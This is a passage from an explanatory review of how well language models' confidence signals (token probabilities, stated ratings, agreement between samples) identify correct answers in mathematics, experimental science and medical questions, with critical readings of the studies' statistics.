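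The model ranked the problems better than it estimated their chances of being solved, with an AUROC of 0.714 for the ranking. The standard error is about 0.10 because there were only nine successes, and the true uncertainty is larger because five of the nine belonged to two groups of related problems. Still, four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% were solved, compared with five of the other 70. The forecasts would therefore have helped a mathematician choose which problems to try first, but they overstated the chance of success for the highest-rated ones.

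## Does it hold when models predict the results of experiments?

Predictions about experiments are harder to judge than conjectures, because a valid proof settles a conjecture, while even a well-informed prediction can fail. A laboratory would benefit from a signal that shows which predictions it can rely on and which experiments it still needs to run.

Tests of such signals have had mixed results. In neuroscience, models were more often right when they were more confident. Across physics, chemistry and biology, models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy. In genetics, the same filter raised accuracy when researchers applied it within each type of prediction, but lowered it when they applied it to all predictions together.

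### Choosing between two possible results

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, a neuroscientist wrote a second version that changed the result, for example from "decreases" to "increases", but kept the background and methods the same. Models and human experts then had to pick the real abstract. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% correct, while 171 human experts averaged 63.4%. The human average rose to 66.2% when only answers from people with the most expertise on the topic were counted.

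The models, which included Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are now old, but their confidence signal is still of interest because it came from their token probabilities. Luo and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each version rather than having the models write answers. They took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, and the size of the gap between the two perplexities as its confidence. For each model, they sorted the cases by this gap, divided them into 20 equal bins and calculated the accuracy in each. Accuracy rose with the gap in all fifteen models, and the experts' accuracy also rose with their own confidence ratings.

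Luo and colleagues tested only discrimination, in the terms used here, although they describe both the models and the experts as well calibrated. With 200 cases in 20 bins, each bin holds only ten, so the accuracy in a single bin is very imprecise. The upward trend in every model is good evidence that the gap ranks answers better than chance, but it does not show how much better.

BrainBench avoids much of the usual problem that perplexity depends on wording as well as content. The two versions share nearly all their words, so an unusual phrase in the methods raises both perplexities. If both versions have $t$ tokens, their perplexities also give the odds that the model assigns to the real one:

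$$\ln\frac{p(\text{real})}{p(\text{altered})} = t\,\bigl(\ln \text{PPL}_{\text{altered}} - \ln \text{PPL}_{\text{real}}\bigr)$$

Suppose a 300-token abstract has a perplexity of 8.0 in its real version and 8.1 in its altered version. The right-hand side is then about 3.7, which means odds of about 42 to 1. In a 150-token abstract, the same odds would correspond to a perplexity difference of about 0.2 rather than 0.1. The plain difference in perplexity therefore overstates confidence on short abstracts relative to long ones, and ranking the cases by the odds might have predicted errors better.

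A more serious objection is that scientists write an abstract after they know the result. The opening sentences may hint at the findings, and a model could use those hints without being able to predict the result from the experiment's design. Luo and colleagues showed that the models used more than the altered words. Accuracy fell sharply when the models saw only the sentences that differed, and it also fell when the surrounding sentences came from other studies in the same subfield. However, these tests cannot show whether the models relied on knowledge of neuroscience or on hints in the abstract. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, because the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, and a standard check for memorised text found no sign of it.

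The models and the experts also tended to find different cases difficult. The average correlation in difficulty was 0.15 between a model and the experts, and 0.75 between two models. Part of this difference is due to noise, because each case had only about five human answers. Still, a model and an expert that make different mistakes can correct each other if each is less confident when wrong.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this idea on 100 further BrainBench cases, which GPT-4 had written under human supervision. They combined the judgments of human experts with those of three Llama 2 chat models. In outline, their formula is

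$$P(\text{version 1 is real}) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\,c_i\,s_i\Bigr)$$

where $s_i$ is +1 if judge $i$ chose version 1 and −1 otherwise, $c_i$ is that judge's confidence, and $w_i$ is a weight learned from other cases. If a model has a large perplexity gap, it can outvote a hesitant expert, but if its gap is close to zero, the expert decides.

Adding a human improved every team of models, even though the models were more accurate than the humans on average. When Yáñez and colleagues set every confidence to 1, so that only the choices counted, teams with a human no longer had a reliable advantage over teams of models. The improvement therefore depended on confidence that varied from case to case. But the researchers chose cases on which humans and models performed fairly similarly, and they point out that a much stronger model would gain less from a human partner.

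However, when the same method was used to recognise objects in blurred photographs, removing confidence did not make the results worse, because the image classifiers gave high probabilities to almost all their answers.

### Can models judge which outcomes are predictable?

BrainBench provides two complete results, one of which is true, but a scientist planning an experiment usually has no such list. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation, with 405 tasks from 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. The tasks came from papers published after March 2025, and the models could not search the web. Each task describes an experiment, and the model must predict its outcome. About 40% are multiple-choice questions, 32% require a written prediction and 28% require a number. In one task, the model must predict how far the output of an optical device will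 drift in 16 minutes, and any answer from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels counts as correct.

The fifteen models answered between 14% and 26% of the tasks correctly. Sehwag and colleagues gave human experts tasks in their own areas, and the experts answered about 20% correctly. Models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the answer, the difficulty of the task, and its feasibility, meaning whether anyone could predict the outcome without running the experiment.

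The experts' feasibility ratings were very informative. Their accuracy was about 5% on tasks they rated impossible to predict and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever ratings they gave. Their average confidence was also a poor guide to which model was more accurate:

| | Average stated confidence, 1 to 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.42 | 25% |
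| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.32 | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.58 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.66 | 17% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 4.73 | 17% |
| Human experts | 2.98 | 20% |

These ratings do not rank answers. Some models used little of the scale. Qwen 3 235B, for example, averaged 4.73, so it must have given at least 73% of its answers the top rating, and most pairs of its answers tied.

Extra information did not make the models' confidence ratings more useful. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the models background knowledge chosen by experts, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average, but stated confidence hardly changed. When the models wrote their own background notes first, many became slightly more confident without becoming more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average confidence, for example, rose from 4.05 to 4.11 while its accuracy fell from 23% to 19%.

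The 80% figure for experts needs some caution because it covers at most about a fifth of the tasks. If experts had given the top feasibility rating more often, their overall accuracy would have been above 20%. They may also have had an advantage in judging predictability if they could look up earlier work, which the models could not do. One physicist's published response cites figures from earlier experiments, including one that had measured nearly the same quantity, so a high feasibility rating may sometimes mean that the expert had found a close precedent. Differences between subjects explain little of the pattern, since the experts' accuracy was 9% in chemistry, 23% in biology and 26% in physics, a much narrower range than the 5% to 80% across feasibility ratings.

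The experts' ratings also predicted the models' accuracy, which was higher on tasks the experts had rated as feasible or easy. Some outcomes were therefore more predictable for the models than others, but the models' own ratings did not reflect this. A laboratory deciding which of a model's predictions to trust would have done better to ask a specialist whether the outcome was predictable than to ask the model how confident it was.

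All of this evidence concerns stated confidence. Sehwag and colleagues did not use token probabilities, partly because many commercial services do not provide them and partly because the probabilities of single tokens may not capture the uncertainty of a whole claim. They also did not measure agreement between samples. Their results therefore do not show whether a different signal from the same models would have worked.

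### Filtering predictions about genes

Stoisser and colleagues wanted to produce training data for biology without paying for laboratory measurements, and they used agreement between samples as part of the signal. Each question is about how one gene responds when researchers reduce the activity of another. The questions come from PerturbQA, a benchmark that Wu, Littman and colleagues (2025) built from large experiments in *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language*. In those experiments, researchers used CRISPR interference to reduce the activity of a chosen gene, then measured the activity of the others in individual cells.

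For each question, a model must predict whether the second gene's activity goes up, goes down or stays unchanged. Such predictions are hard to make from memory. Wu and colleagues found that only about 3% of the gene pairs in their test sets are known to interact physically, in any species, and only about 20% share any annotation in the databases they used. They also found that existing methods, including standard ways of prompting language models, performed poorly.

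Stoisser and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write nine reasoning traces for each question, one by always taking the most probable token and eight by sampling. They kept the first trace and its answer, and used the other eight to calculate the first trace's CoCoA score, a measure of uncertainty that combines perplexity with consistency. They then grouped these first traces by answer and selected the least uncertain in each group. Because they kept one trace per question, their 48,000 traces represent 48,000 predictions.

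Accuracy was 0.42 across the full set of traces. It rose to 0.44 in the least uncertain 20%, 0.45 in the least uncertain 10% and 0.49 in the least uncertain 1% (480 traces). In a repeat of the test with 4,000 traces from Qwen3-32B, an open model, accuracy rose from 0.49 overall to 0.53 in the least uncertain 1%. That subset has only 40 traces, so the standard error is about 0.08 and chance could easily produce a difference of 0.04.

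The results for Gemini look less uniform when divided by prediction. The figures below are precisions, meaning the share of predictions of each type that were right:

| Prediction | All traces | Least uncertain 10% | Least uncertain 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 7% | 12% | 23% |
| Down | 8% | 11% | 12% |
| Unchanged | 93% | 88% | 88% |

The first row gives the best evidence for the filter. A laboratory looking for genes that become more active would find one in about 14 attempts if it tested all the "up" predictions, but almost one in four if it tested only the least uncertain 1%. This could save a lot of work, even though 77% of the predictions in that 1% are still wrong. Among "unchanged" predictions, however, the least uncertain ones were right less often than the rest.

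The precision of "unchanged" predictions is high mostly because that outcome is so common. The published precision and recall figures imply that roughly 80–90% of the genes did not change. (Recall is the share of cases with a given outcome that the model predicted correctly.) Always guessing "unchanged" would therefore have an accuracy of 0.8 to 0.9, far above any that Stoisser and colleagues report, but it would find none of the genes that respond. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because it can rise just from a subset containing more predictions of the most common outcome.

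### Why did the same filter lower accuracy?

Stoisser and colleagues also tried keeping the least uncertain 10% of all traces, without first sorting them by answer. This lowered accuracy from 0.22 to 0.16, while filtering within each answer raised it to 0.25. Both filters used the same CoCoA scores. By the formula for a pass-or-fail signal in the previous section, the AUROC is about 0.48 for the global filter, slightly worse than chance, and 0.51 for the filter within answers, slightly better than chance.

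This happened because uncertainty differed between types of answer. The published figures imply that about 17% of all traces predicted "unchanged", compared with only about 6% of the traces that passed the global filter. Traces that predicted a change must therefore have had lower CoCoA scores on average. This makes sense if a predicted change usually comes with a familiar mechanism, such as a stress response that switches on a protective gene. Nine traces that describe the same mechanism will resemble one another, while traces that argue two genes are unrelated can do so in many ways. As a result, the global filter kept fluent, consistent explanations of predicted changes, most of which did not happen.

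The global filter removed most of the predictions that a gene would be unchanged, which is the most common outcome. Recall for unchanged genes fell from 0.19 to 0.06, while recall for genes that went up or down rose slightly. These figures contradict the paper's explanation that global filtering leaves the rarer outcomes underrepresented.

Filtering within answers avoids this problem, but a biologist can then use the signal only to choose among predictions that give the same answer, such as several "down" predictions. The signal can't show whether a "down" prediction for one gene deserves more trust than an "unchanged" prediction for another.

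The accuracy for the full set of traces is 0.42 in the paper's main results but 0.22 in these comparisons. The precision and recall figures are the same in both places except for the recall for "unchanged", which is 0.39 in the main results and 0.19 in the comparisons. The same traces cannot produce both sets of figures, because fixing the numbers of "up" and "down" predictions also fixes the number of "unchanged" predictions.

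The lower figures are more plausible, because an accuracy of 0.49 in the least uncertain 1% doesn't fit the published precision and recall. Overall accuracy is the average of the recalls for the three outcomes, weighted by how common each outcome is. In this subset, the recalls in the main results are 0.43 for "up", 0.69 for "down" and 0.41 for "unchanged", so they can average 0.49 only if at least 23% of the genes went down. But with a precision of only 12% for "down", the model would then have made more "down" predictions than there were traces, which is impossible. The published precision and recall fit an accuracy of about 0.42 to 0.44, so the true improvement was probably smaller than the reported rise from 0.42 to 0.49. The figures for filtering within answers and across them pass the same check.

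Most of the small improvement also came from agreement between traces. Keeping the 10% of traces within each answer that agreed best with their samples gave an accuracy of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the full CoCoA score.

### What does training on low-uncertainty traces show?

The purpose of the filter was to choose traces for training another model. Stoisser and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to reproduce the traces and answers, then tested it on separate questions from PerturbQA:

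| Traces used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Random 10% | 0.48 |
| All, unfiltered | 0.52 |
| Least uncertain 10% within each answer | 0.57 |
| Traces with answers checked against true labels | 0.62 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the filtered traces, scored 0.50 on the same test, lower than the model trained on them. Training on the filtered traces also produced a better model than training on ten times as many unfiltered ones. The advantage of 0.09 over the random sample is about 2.5 times its standard error, but that error reflects only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs. The 10% cut-off was chosen because it gave the best accuracy in preliminary runs, which could favour the filtered set if those runs used the same test questions.

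The model learned something about which genes do not respond from the filtered traces, so the improvement did not come only from guessing the common answer more often. After training on the random sample, its "unchanged" predictions were right 79% of the time, about as often as that outcome occurs in the test. After training on the filtered traces, they were right 91% of the time. The model's overall accuracy was still well below the roughly 0.8 it would have scored by always predicting "unchanged".

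Why the filtered traces helped is less clear. Their answers were only about 3 percentage points more accurate than the random sample's, which seems too little to explain a 9-point advantage. The filter also selects for predictable text and for explanations that recur across samples, and a model may learn more easily from such text whether or not it is correct. A comparison set with similar perplexity but lower agreement would help separate the effect of predictability from that of agreement.

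The result is also weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning, because the test scores only the final answer and a model can learn which genes tend to respond without learning why. Stoisser and colleagues did not check whether the steps in low-uncertainty traces were true, apart from a biologist's comments on example traces. Checking the answers against real measurements still produced the best model, so low uncertainty was only a partial substitute for laboratory data.

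### Why do the tests disagree?

A more recent benchmark, EDB-Bio, helps explain the disagreement. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a hypothesis in biology, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cell, along with up to 16 results from related experiments. The models had to state the probability that the hypothesis was true. The benchmark covers drug experiments, tests of which genes cancer cells need to survive, and genetic associations in human populations. Half of the hypotheses in each group are true.

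| Test | Task | Signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | Choose one of two abstracts | Gap in perplexity | Accuracy rose with the gap in every model |
| SciPredict | Predict an outcome as a choice, text or number | Stated rating from 1 to 5 | No consistent relation to accuracy |
| Gene responses | Predict up, down or unchanged | CoCoA | Slight improvement within answers, loss across them |
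| EDB-Bio | Judge whether a hypothesis is true | Stated probability | AUROC of about 0.75, but poor calibration |

On EDB-Bio, the stated probabilities of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. Stated confidence can therefore rank scientific predictions fairly well, at least in these newer models and when the prompt includes relevant evidence. This counts against the simplest explanation, that only token probabilities contain useful information, although Luo and colleagues warn that asking a model for its judgment may be less reliable than using its probabilities.

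The difference may be partly due to the scale. SciPredict allowed only five ratings, and some models mainly used the top one or two. Probabilities allow finer distinctions, although the models on EDB-Bio still used fewer than 100 different values.

The standard for a correct answer probably matters more. In BrainBench, a model only has to prefer the true result to one false alternative. In SciPredict, it may correctly predict that a quantity will rise and still fail because its number falls outside the accepted range. Some of the written questions are just as strict. One, about fear in mice, has seven criteria covering the effects of switching a brain pathway on or off in two places. A model could be justifiably confident about the main effect and still get the question wrong. Sehwag and colleagues found that accuracy on the same experiments fell when they removed the options from multiple-choice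 questions and asked for written answers.

The results also depend on how common each outcome is. On EDB-Bio, the models' probabilities were too low on average, and their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but they mean confidence in the hypothesis, not in the model's answer. A model that gives a true hypothesis a probability of 10% is, in the sense used elsewhere in this field, 90% confident in a wrong answer. Low probabilities would often be reasonable in practice, since most genes in PerturbQA did not respond, but they are a mistake on EDB-Bio, where half of the hypotheses are true. Telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration only modestly and made their ranking worse, so a wrong assumption about how many hypotheses are true can't be the whole explanation.

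These differences occur together, so we cannot tell from the existing results how much each one matters. Researchers could use the multiple-choice questions in SciPredict to compare the probability that an open model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, gives to each option with the same model's stated rating. If the probabilities tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones and the ratings did not, the choice of signal would be a large part of the explanation.

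Even a signal that ranks hypotheses well may not reflect a sound use of evidence. Igoe and colleagues showed the experimental results one at a time and measured how much each changed the model's stated probability $p_k$:

$$w_k = \ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - \ln\frac{p_{k-1}}{1-p_{k-1}}$$

They then compared these changes with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. On average, every model changed its probabilities too much. Qwen3-30B-A3B without a reasoning trace was the most extreme, with changes about eight times too large. If one result moved this model from 30% to 60%, the evidence would on average have justified a move to only about 34%. The order of the results also affected the final probability, although the evidence was the same.

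Training reduced these problems to different degrees. Igoe and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on known outcomes. A version that outputs a probability directly, rather than writing it in text, had the best AUROC (0.820) and Brier score (0.177), but it still changed its probability more than twice as much as it should have in response to individual results. A version trained to write its probability in text came closest to changing it by the right amount, although it ranked the hypotheses less well. Good final probabilities are therefore weak evidence that a model has weighed each result correctly.

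Adjusting the untrained model's probabilities using known outcomes brought their calibration close to that of the trained models, but the model needed training on the subject itself to get better at ranking true hypotheses above false ones. Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of the three areas of biology and tested it on the third. Its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, perhaps because half of the hypotheses were true in every area, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not carry over. Measured by the Brier score, the model kept 70% of the benefit of full training when the new area was drug experiments, but only 26% when it was genetic associations.

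## Does it hold in medicine?

In medicine, the usual proposal is to have a doctor check only the answers that an uncertainty signal marks as doubtful. This is safe only if those answers include most of the model's errors, so it depends on discrimination. Most of the evidence comes from licensing exams, whose multiple-choice questions each have one correct option. Recent models answer nearly all of these questions correctly. For example, GPT-5 scored 95.84% on the MedQA collection of exam questions, according to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026). Most studies of uncertainty used older models, so their results are a better guide to how the signals behave than to how often a current model is wrong.

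### Stated confidence

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models on 655 examination questions in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. GPT-4 reworded each question twice, which made 1,965 in total, though three versions of one question provide less evidence than three different questions. Each model chose an answer and divided 100% of confidence among the four options. Six of the results were:

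| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Across all 12 models, confidence averaged 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The paper describes GPT-4o's gap of 5.4 points as the largest, but its table gives Llama-3-70B a gap of 5.9. Even these gaps are small compared with how much confidence varied between answers. GPT-4o's confidence had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so its AUROC would be only about 0.60 if the values were roughly normally distributed.

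Omar and colleagues emphasise that the less accurate models tended to be more confident (a correlation of −0.40). This correlation compares averages across models, so it doesn't help a doctor decide which answer to doubt. Qwen2-72B's average confidence was 57.7%, almost exactly its accuracy, but its confidence was only 2 percentage points higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

Newer models were better calibrated in a study by Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. They took 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA and asked six models for an answer, then for a confidence from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE (0.060, 88.6% accuracy), followed by GPT-5 (0.063, 91.1% accuracy). Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but had an ECE of 0.094, about what it would have scored by claiming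 nearly 100% confidence in every answer. The paper gives no AUROC, so these figures do not show whether the models were less confident when they were wrong.

Average ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin, where accuracy was highest, to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where it was lowest. As with the harder science tests, the higher ECE may reflect only the difficulty of the questions. A doctor still has reason to trust a model's stated confidence less in preventive medicine.

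### Token probabilities on the same questions

In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave 2,522 MedQA questions to nine models. The models replied with an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, without reasoning first. The researchers also recorded the probability of the letter's token. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o. Token probability did better in every model, with AUROCs from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o.

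The token probabilities were also close to 1 most of the time. The best cut-off for GPT-4o rounds to 100%, but 98% of its answers above it were right, compared with 66% of those below. Probabilities that all look high, like those Müller and colleagues found in many instruction-tuned models, can therefore still rank answers well if the program keeps enough decimal places.

Token probabilities are less useful as literal probabilities. GPT-4o's had a Brier score of 0.09, barely better than the 0.10 it would have scored by assigning every answer 89% confidence, its overall accuracy. Gemma 2-9b scored 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by assigning every answer 50%.

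The advantage of token probability held for questions in English, French and Chinese, and for basic science and clinical knowledge. It was weakest for small models on questions from mainland China, where Phi-3-Mini's AUROC fell to 0.56. Entropy over the answer letters did about as well as the probability of the chosen letter. Perplexity did worse, with an AUROC of 0.77 rather than 0.84 for Llama-3.1-70B, probably because it also covers the fixed wording of the reply.

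This success depends on the answer being a single letter. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) had ten open models write longer answers to 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. The average token probability over the whole answer was poorly calibrated and separated correct answers from incorrect ones poorly, probably because it also reflects uncertainty about wording.

### Agreement between samples

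Testoni and Calixto got their best results overall with semantic entropy, which they measured by sampling ten answers per question and grouping them by the option chosen. An earlier study by Savage and colleagues also found that agreement between samples was the best signal for medical questions.

But the quality of the signal varied with the specialty, the type of question and the model. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the best AUROC overall. In obstetrics and gynaecology it answered only 51% of the questions correctly, but its uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other model's did. Its calibration was among the worst. OpenBioLLM-70B, which had extra training on biomedical text, was the most accurate model on questions about procedures and operations, but its uncertainty on those questions was the least reliable. A hospital therefore can't assume that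 the most accurate model will also have the most reliable uncertainty.

All ten models scored between 27% and 35% in speech and language pathology, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but between 67% and 93% in clinical psychology. Since every model did so poorly in speech and language pathology, many of its reference answers may be wrong, in which case the uncertainty measured there means little.

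Testoni and Calixto also tested a signal that needs only one response. For two reasoning models, they counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of the word "Wait" in each trace. They then trained a simple regression on graded answers to turn these counts into a confidence score. The score came close to semantic entropy in both discrimination and calibration. They trained the regression on 40% of the same question collection, so it may do less well on a different kind of case.

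### Questions designed to defeat habitual reasoning

Exam questions resemble thousands of others in a model's training data. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 questions in which the familiar response is wrong. The questions are based on the Einstellung effect, the tendency to keep using a habitual method when a problem needs a different one.

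Such a question starts with a common pattern, such as a patient on blood-thinning drugs who develops a bleed in the brain. The question includes the usual cues and offers the bleed as an option, but it also states that the patient has no brain, which makes the bleed impossible. In other questions, a test result is near the usual threshold for treatment, but another fact about the patient means the threshold doesn't apply. Just over half of the questions include an option to seek more information, which is sometimes the right choice because the case does not yet justify a diagnosis or treatment. A question was included only if at least two of three physicians thought it reasonable for a medical graduate.

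Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50% each) and o1 (48%). In a question involving an amputated limb, o1 chose to recheck the blood pressure, explaining that it could be measured on the forehead with special cuffs that do not in fact exist. These models date from 2024 and January 2025, and newer ones may avoid many of the traps.

Kim and colleagues measured confidence by asking each question 15 times and calculating how often the answers agreed. The leading models' answers agreed much more often than their accuracy justified, and smaller models were even more overconfident. On 254 ordinary clinical questions from MMLU-Pro, the same models had much better accuracy and Brier scores.

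This comparison shows that the models' agreement did not fall enough to warn a user that the questions had become harder. It doesn't establish that agreement is a better signal on ordinary questions, because even a model that gave the same answer all 15 times to every question would have a worse Brier score on the harder set.

The sampling method may also have exaggerated the overconfidence. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could and varied the prompts only by changing the patient's age by up to ten days. Such small changes are unlikely to alter a model's answer, so sampling at a higher temperature might have shown more uncertainty.

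There were 20 questions out of 100 that most of the physicians got wrong. The physicians averaged 36% on these, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51%, about the same as on the whole set. Different questions were therefore difficult for the model and for the physicians, which would help a doctor reviewing the model's answers catch some of its errors.

### Finding where seizures start

*Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,269 descriptions of epileptic seizures from clinical practice instead of examination questions. The models estimated how likely each seizure was to have begun in each of seven brain regions. The reference answers came from patients whose seizures stopped after surgeons removed the region.

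The study calculates confidence from the entropy of the seven likelihoods, in the same way as Yax and colleagues calculated output consistency. Confidence is 0 if the likelihoods are equal and 1 if one region is given 100%. Dani and colleagues contrast this measure with a model's own assessment of its confidence. However, the model writes the likelihoods as percentages in its answer, so the measure is a form of stated confidence, not an entropy of token probabilities.

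Better prompts raised both confidence and accuracy. The study measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Compared with a plain prompt, the reported improvements were:

| Prompt | Rise in average confidence | Median rise in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 13.75% | 6.49% |
| Examples with an expert's reasoning | 21% | 9.49% |
| Self-consistency, with five attempts | 35.25% | 10.02% |

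Self-consistency raised confidence far more than the expert's reasoning did, but it improved F1 by only about half a point more. In this study, the method selects the attempt whose likelihoods are closest to the median of all five and reports that attempt's confidence, regardless of how well the five agreed. Telling Mixtral-8x7B that it was an expert epileptologist instead of an AI assistant also raised its confidence more than its F1, by 8% compared with 4.5%.

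Confidence and accuracy rose together across prompts, but the paper doesn't report confidence separately for right and wrong predictions, so it doesn't show whether confidence identifies the right answers under any one prompt. Its Brier scores improved with prompting, but its calibration formulas use the likelihood the model gave to the true region, and a doctor would not know which region that is. The formula printed for the calibration plots counts a confident wrong prediction as low confidence, because the model gave the true region a low likelihood.

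GPT-4 and Mixtral had average F1 scores of about 52% and 51%. Two clinicians scored 49% and 47%, but they judged only 81 descriptions. The margin of error is therefore about 11 points, which is too large to show that either the models or the clinicians did better.

One clinician then rated 81 explanations from each of the two models, without knowing which model had written them:

| Finding | GPT-4 | Mixtral |
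|---|---|---|
| Explanation rated correct | 57% | 30% |
| Explanation rated complete | 65% | 35% |
| Contained an error in recalled knowledge | 17% | 43% |
| Contained incorrect reasoning | 21% | 38% |
| Accuracy of cited sources | 76% | 19% |

Two authors checked the citations separately. The models were almost equally good at locating seizures, but Mixtral's explanations were much worse. For a patient whose right arm made sudden, flinging movements, both models correctly chose the frontal lobe. But Mixtral placed the origin on the right side, although the left side of the brain controls the right arm, and gave incorrect evidence for its answer. The study did not test whether explanations were better when confidence was higher, so a doctor can't use the study's confidence measure to decide which explanations to trust.

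### How do clinical cases differ from examination questions?

Unlike an exam question, which normally contains all the information needed to answer it, a patient's first description is often incomplete. Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham tested 21 models and found that their reasoning was still limited at initial diagnosis, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*.

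In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 between 1% and 100% of each case and compared 27 ways of estimating confidence. The cases came from MedQA, with the answer options removed, and from two sets of doctor-patient consultations. Accuracy rose steadily as the models received more of each case.

The best signal depended on the type of case. Agreement between samples best separated correct from incorrect answers on the MedQA cases, where stated confidence did poorly. In the consultations, stated confidence did better than both agreement and token probabilities. Llama-3.1's token entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 on MedQA but 0.50, no better than chance, on one set of consultations. The strong results for token probabilities on examination questions therefore may not hold in conversations with patients.

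Ren and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, medical terms can span several tokens. In a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity", the first token, "Ant", had a much lower probability than the rest, which were almost certain and raised the average to a misleading 0.75. Second, a model may favour common diseases. If a patient reports only a fever, it may answer "flu" every time, even though a cold or pneumonia would also fit. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments do not show how much of the difference they explain.

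GPT-4.1's average stated confidence rose with its accuracy as it received more information, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all three sets of cases. But each correlation is based on only six averages. A confidence score that simply rose with the length of the case could correlate with accuracy just as strongly, without distinguishing right from wrong diagnoses among patients who had given the same amount of information.

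The researchers' own method, MedConf, checks for missing evidence. It retrieves medical texts about the proposed diagnosis, lists the expected symptoms and marks each one as supported, missing or contradicted. The model turns these marks into a confidence score. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, MedConf gave appendicitis a confidence of 30 out of 100 because important symptoms were missing. On one set of consultations, its AUROC with Llama-3.1 was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. The check covers only the proposed diagnosis, so another disease with the same symptoms could go unnoticed.

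Conflicting evidence may lower a model's confidence less than missing evidence does. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short cases in which gpt-4.1-nano had to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression. Leaving out information lowered the model's stated confidence by about 5 points, but adding conflicting evidence hardly changed it. In cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline and some signs of depression, the model was right 44% of the time with an average confidence of 73%, though this result comes from only nine answers to three cases. The model's overall AUROC of about 0.88 is also uncertain because it made only seven errors. GPT-5.5 made none, so the test could not measure how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

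Other tests found that models often fail to recognise when a case is uncertain. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble identifying questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. A reanalysis, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), argues that this ability is separate from having higher confidence in right answers. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested models on hospital records. The best model not trained for the task had an accuracy of only 0.057 at recognising diagnostic uncertainty, while models trained for it reached 0.594 to 0.658. This suggests that models can learn the task but that ordinary training does not teach it.

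Clinical cases can also have more than one acceptable answer. Some seizure descriptions in the epilepsy data are linked to several brain regions, and early symptoms may fit several diseases. High entropy may then be appropriate, and complete agreement on one diagnosis can be a warning sign. A shortlist may be more useful than a single confidence score. Testoni and Calixto tested conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to set how many options a shortlist needs to contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. With a target of 90%, DeepSeek-R1-70B's shortlists contained the right answer 93.8% of the time and averaged 1.18 options. Llama-3.1-70B's shortlists were shorter but contained it only 85.5% of the time. The test used exam questions with one correct option, so the method remains untested on cases where several diagnoses are reasonable.

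### Which answers could a doctor leave unchecked?

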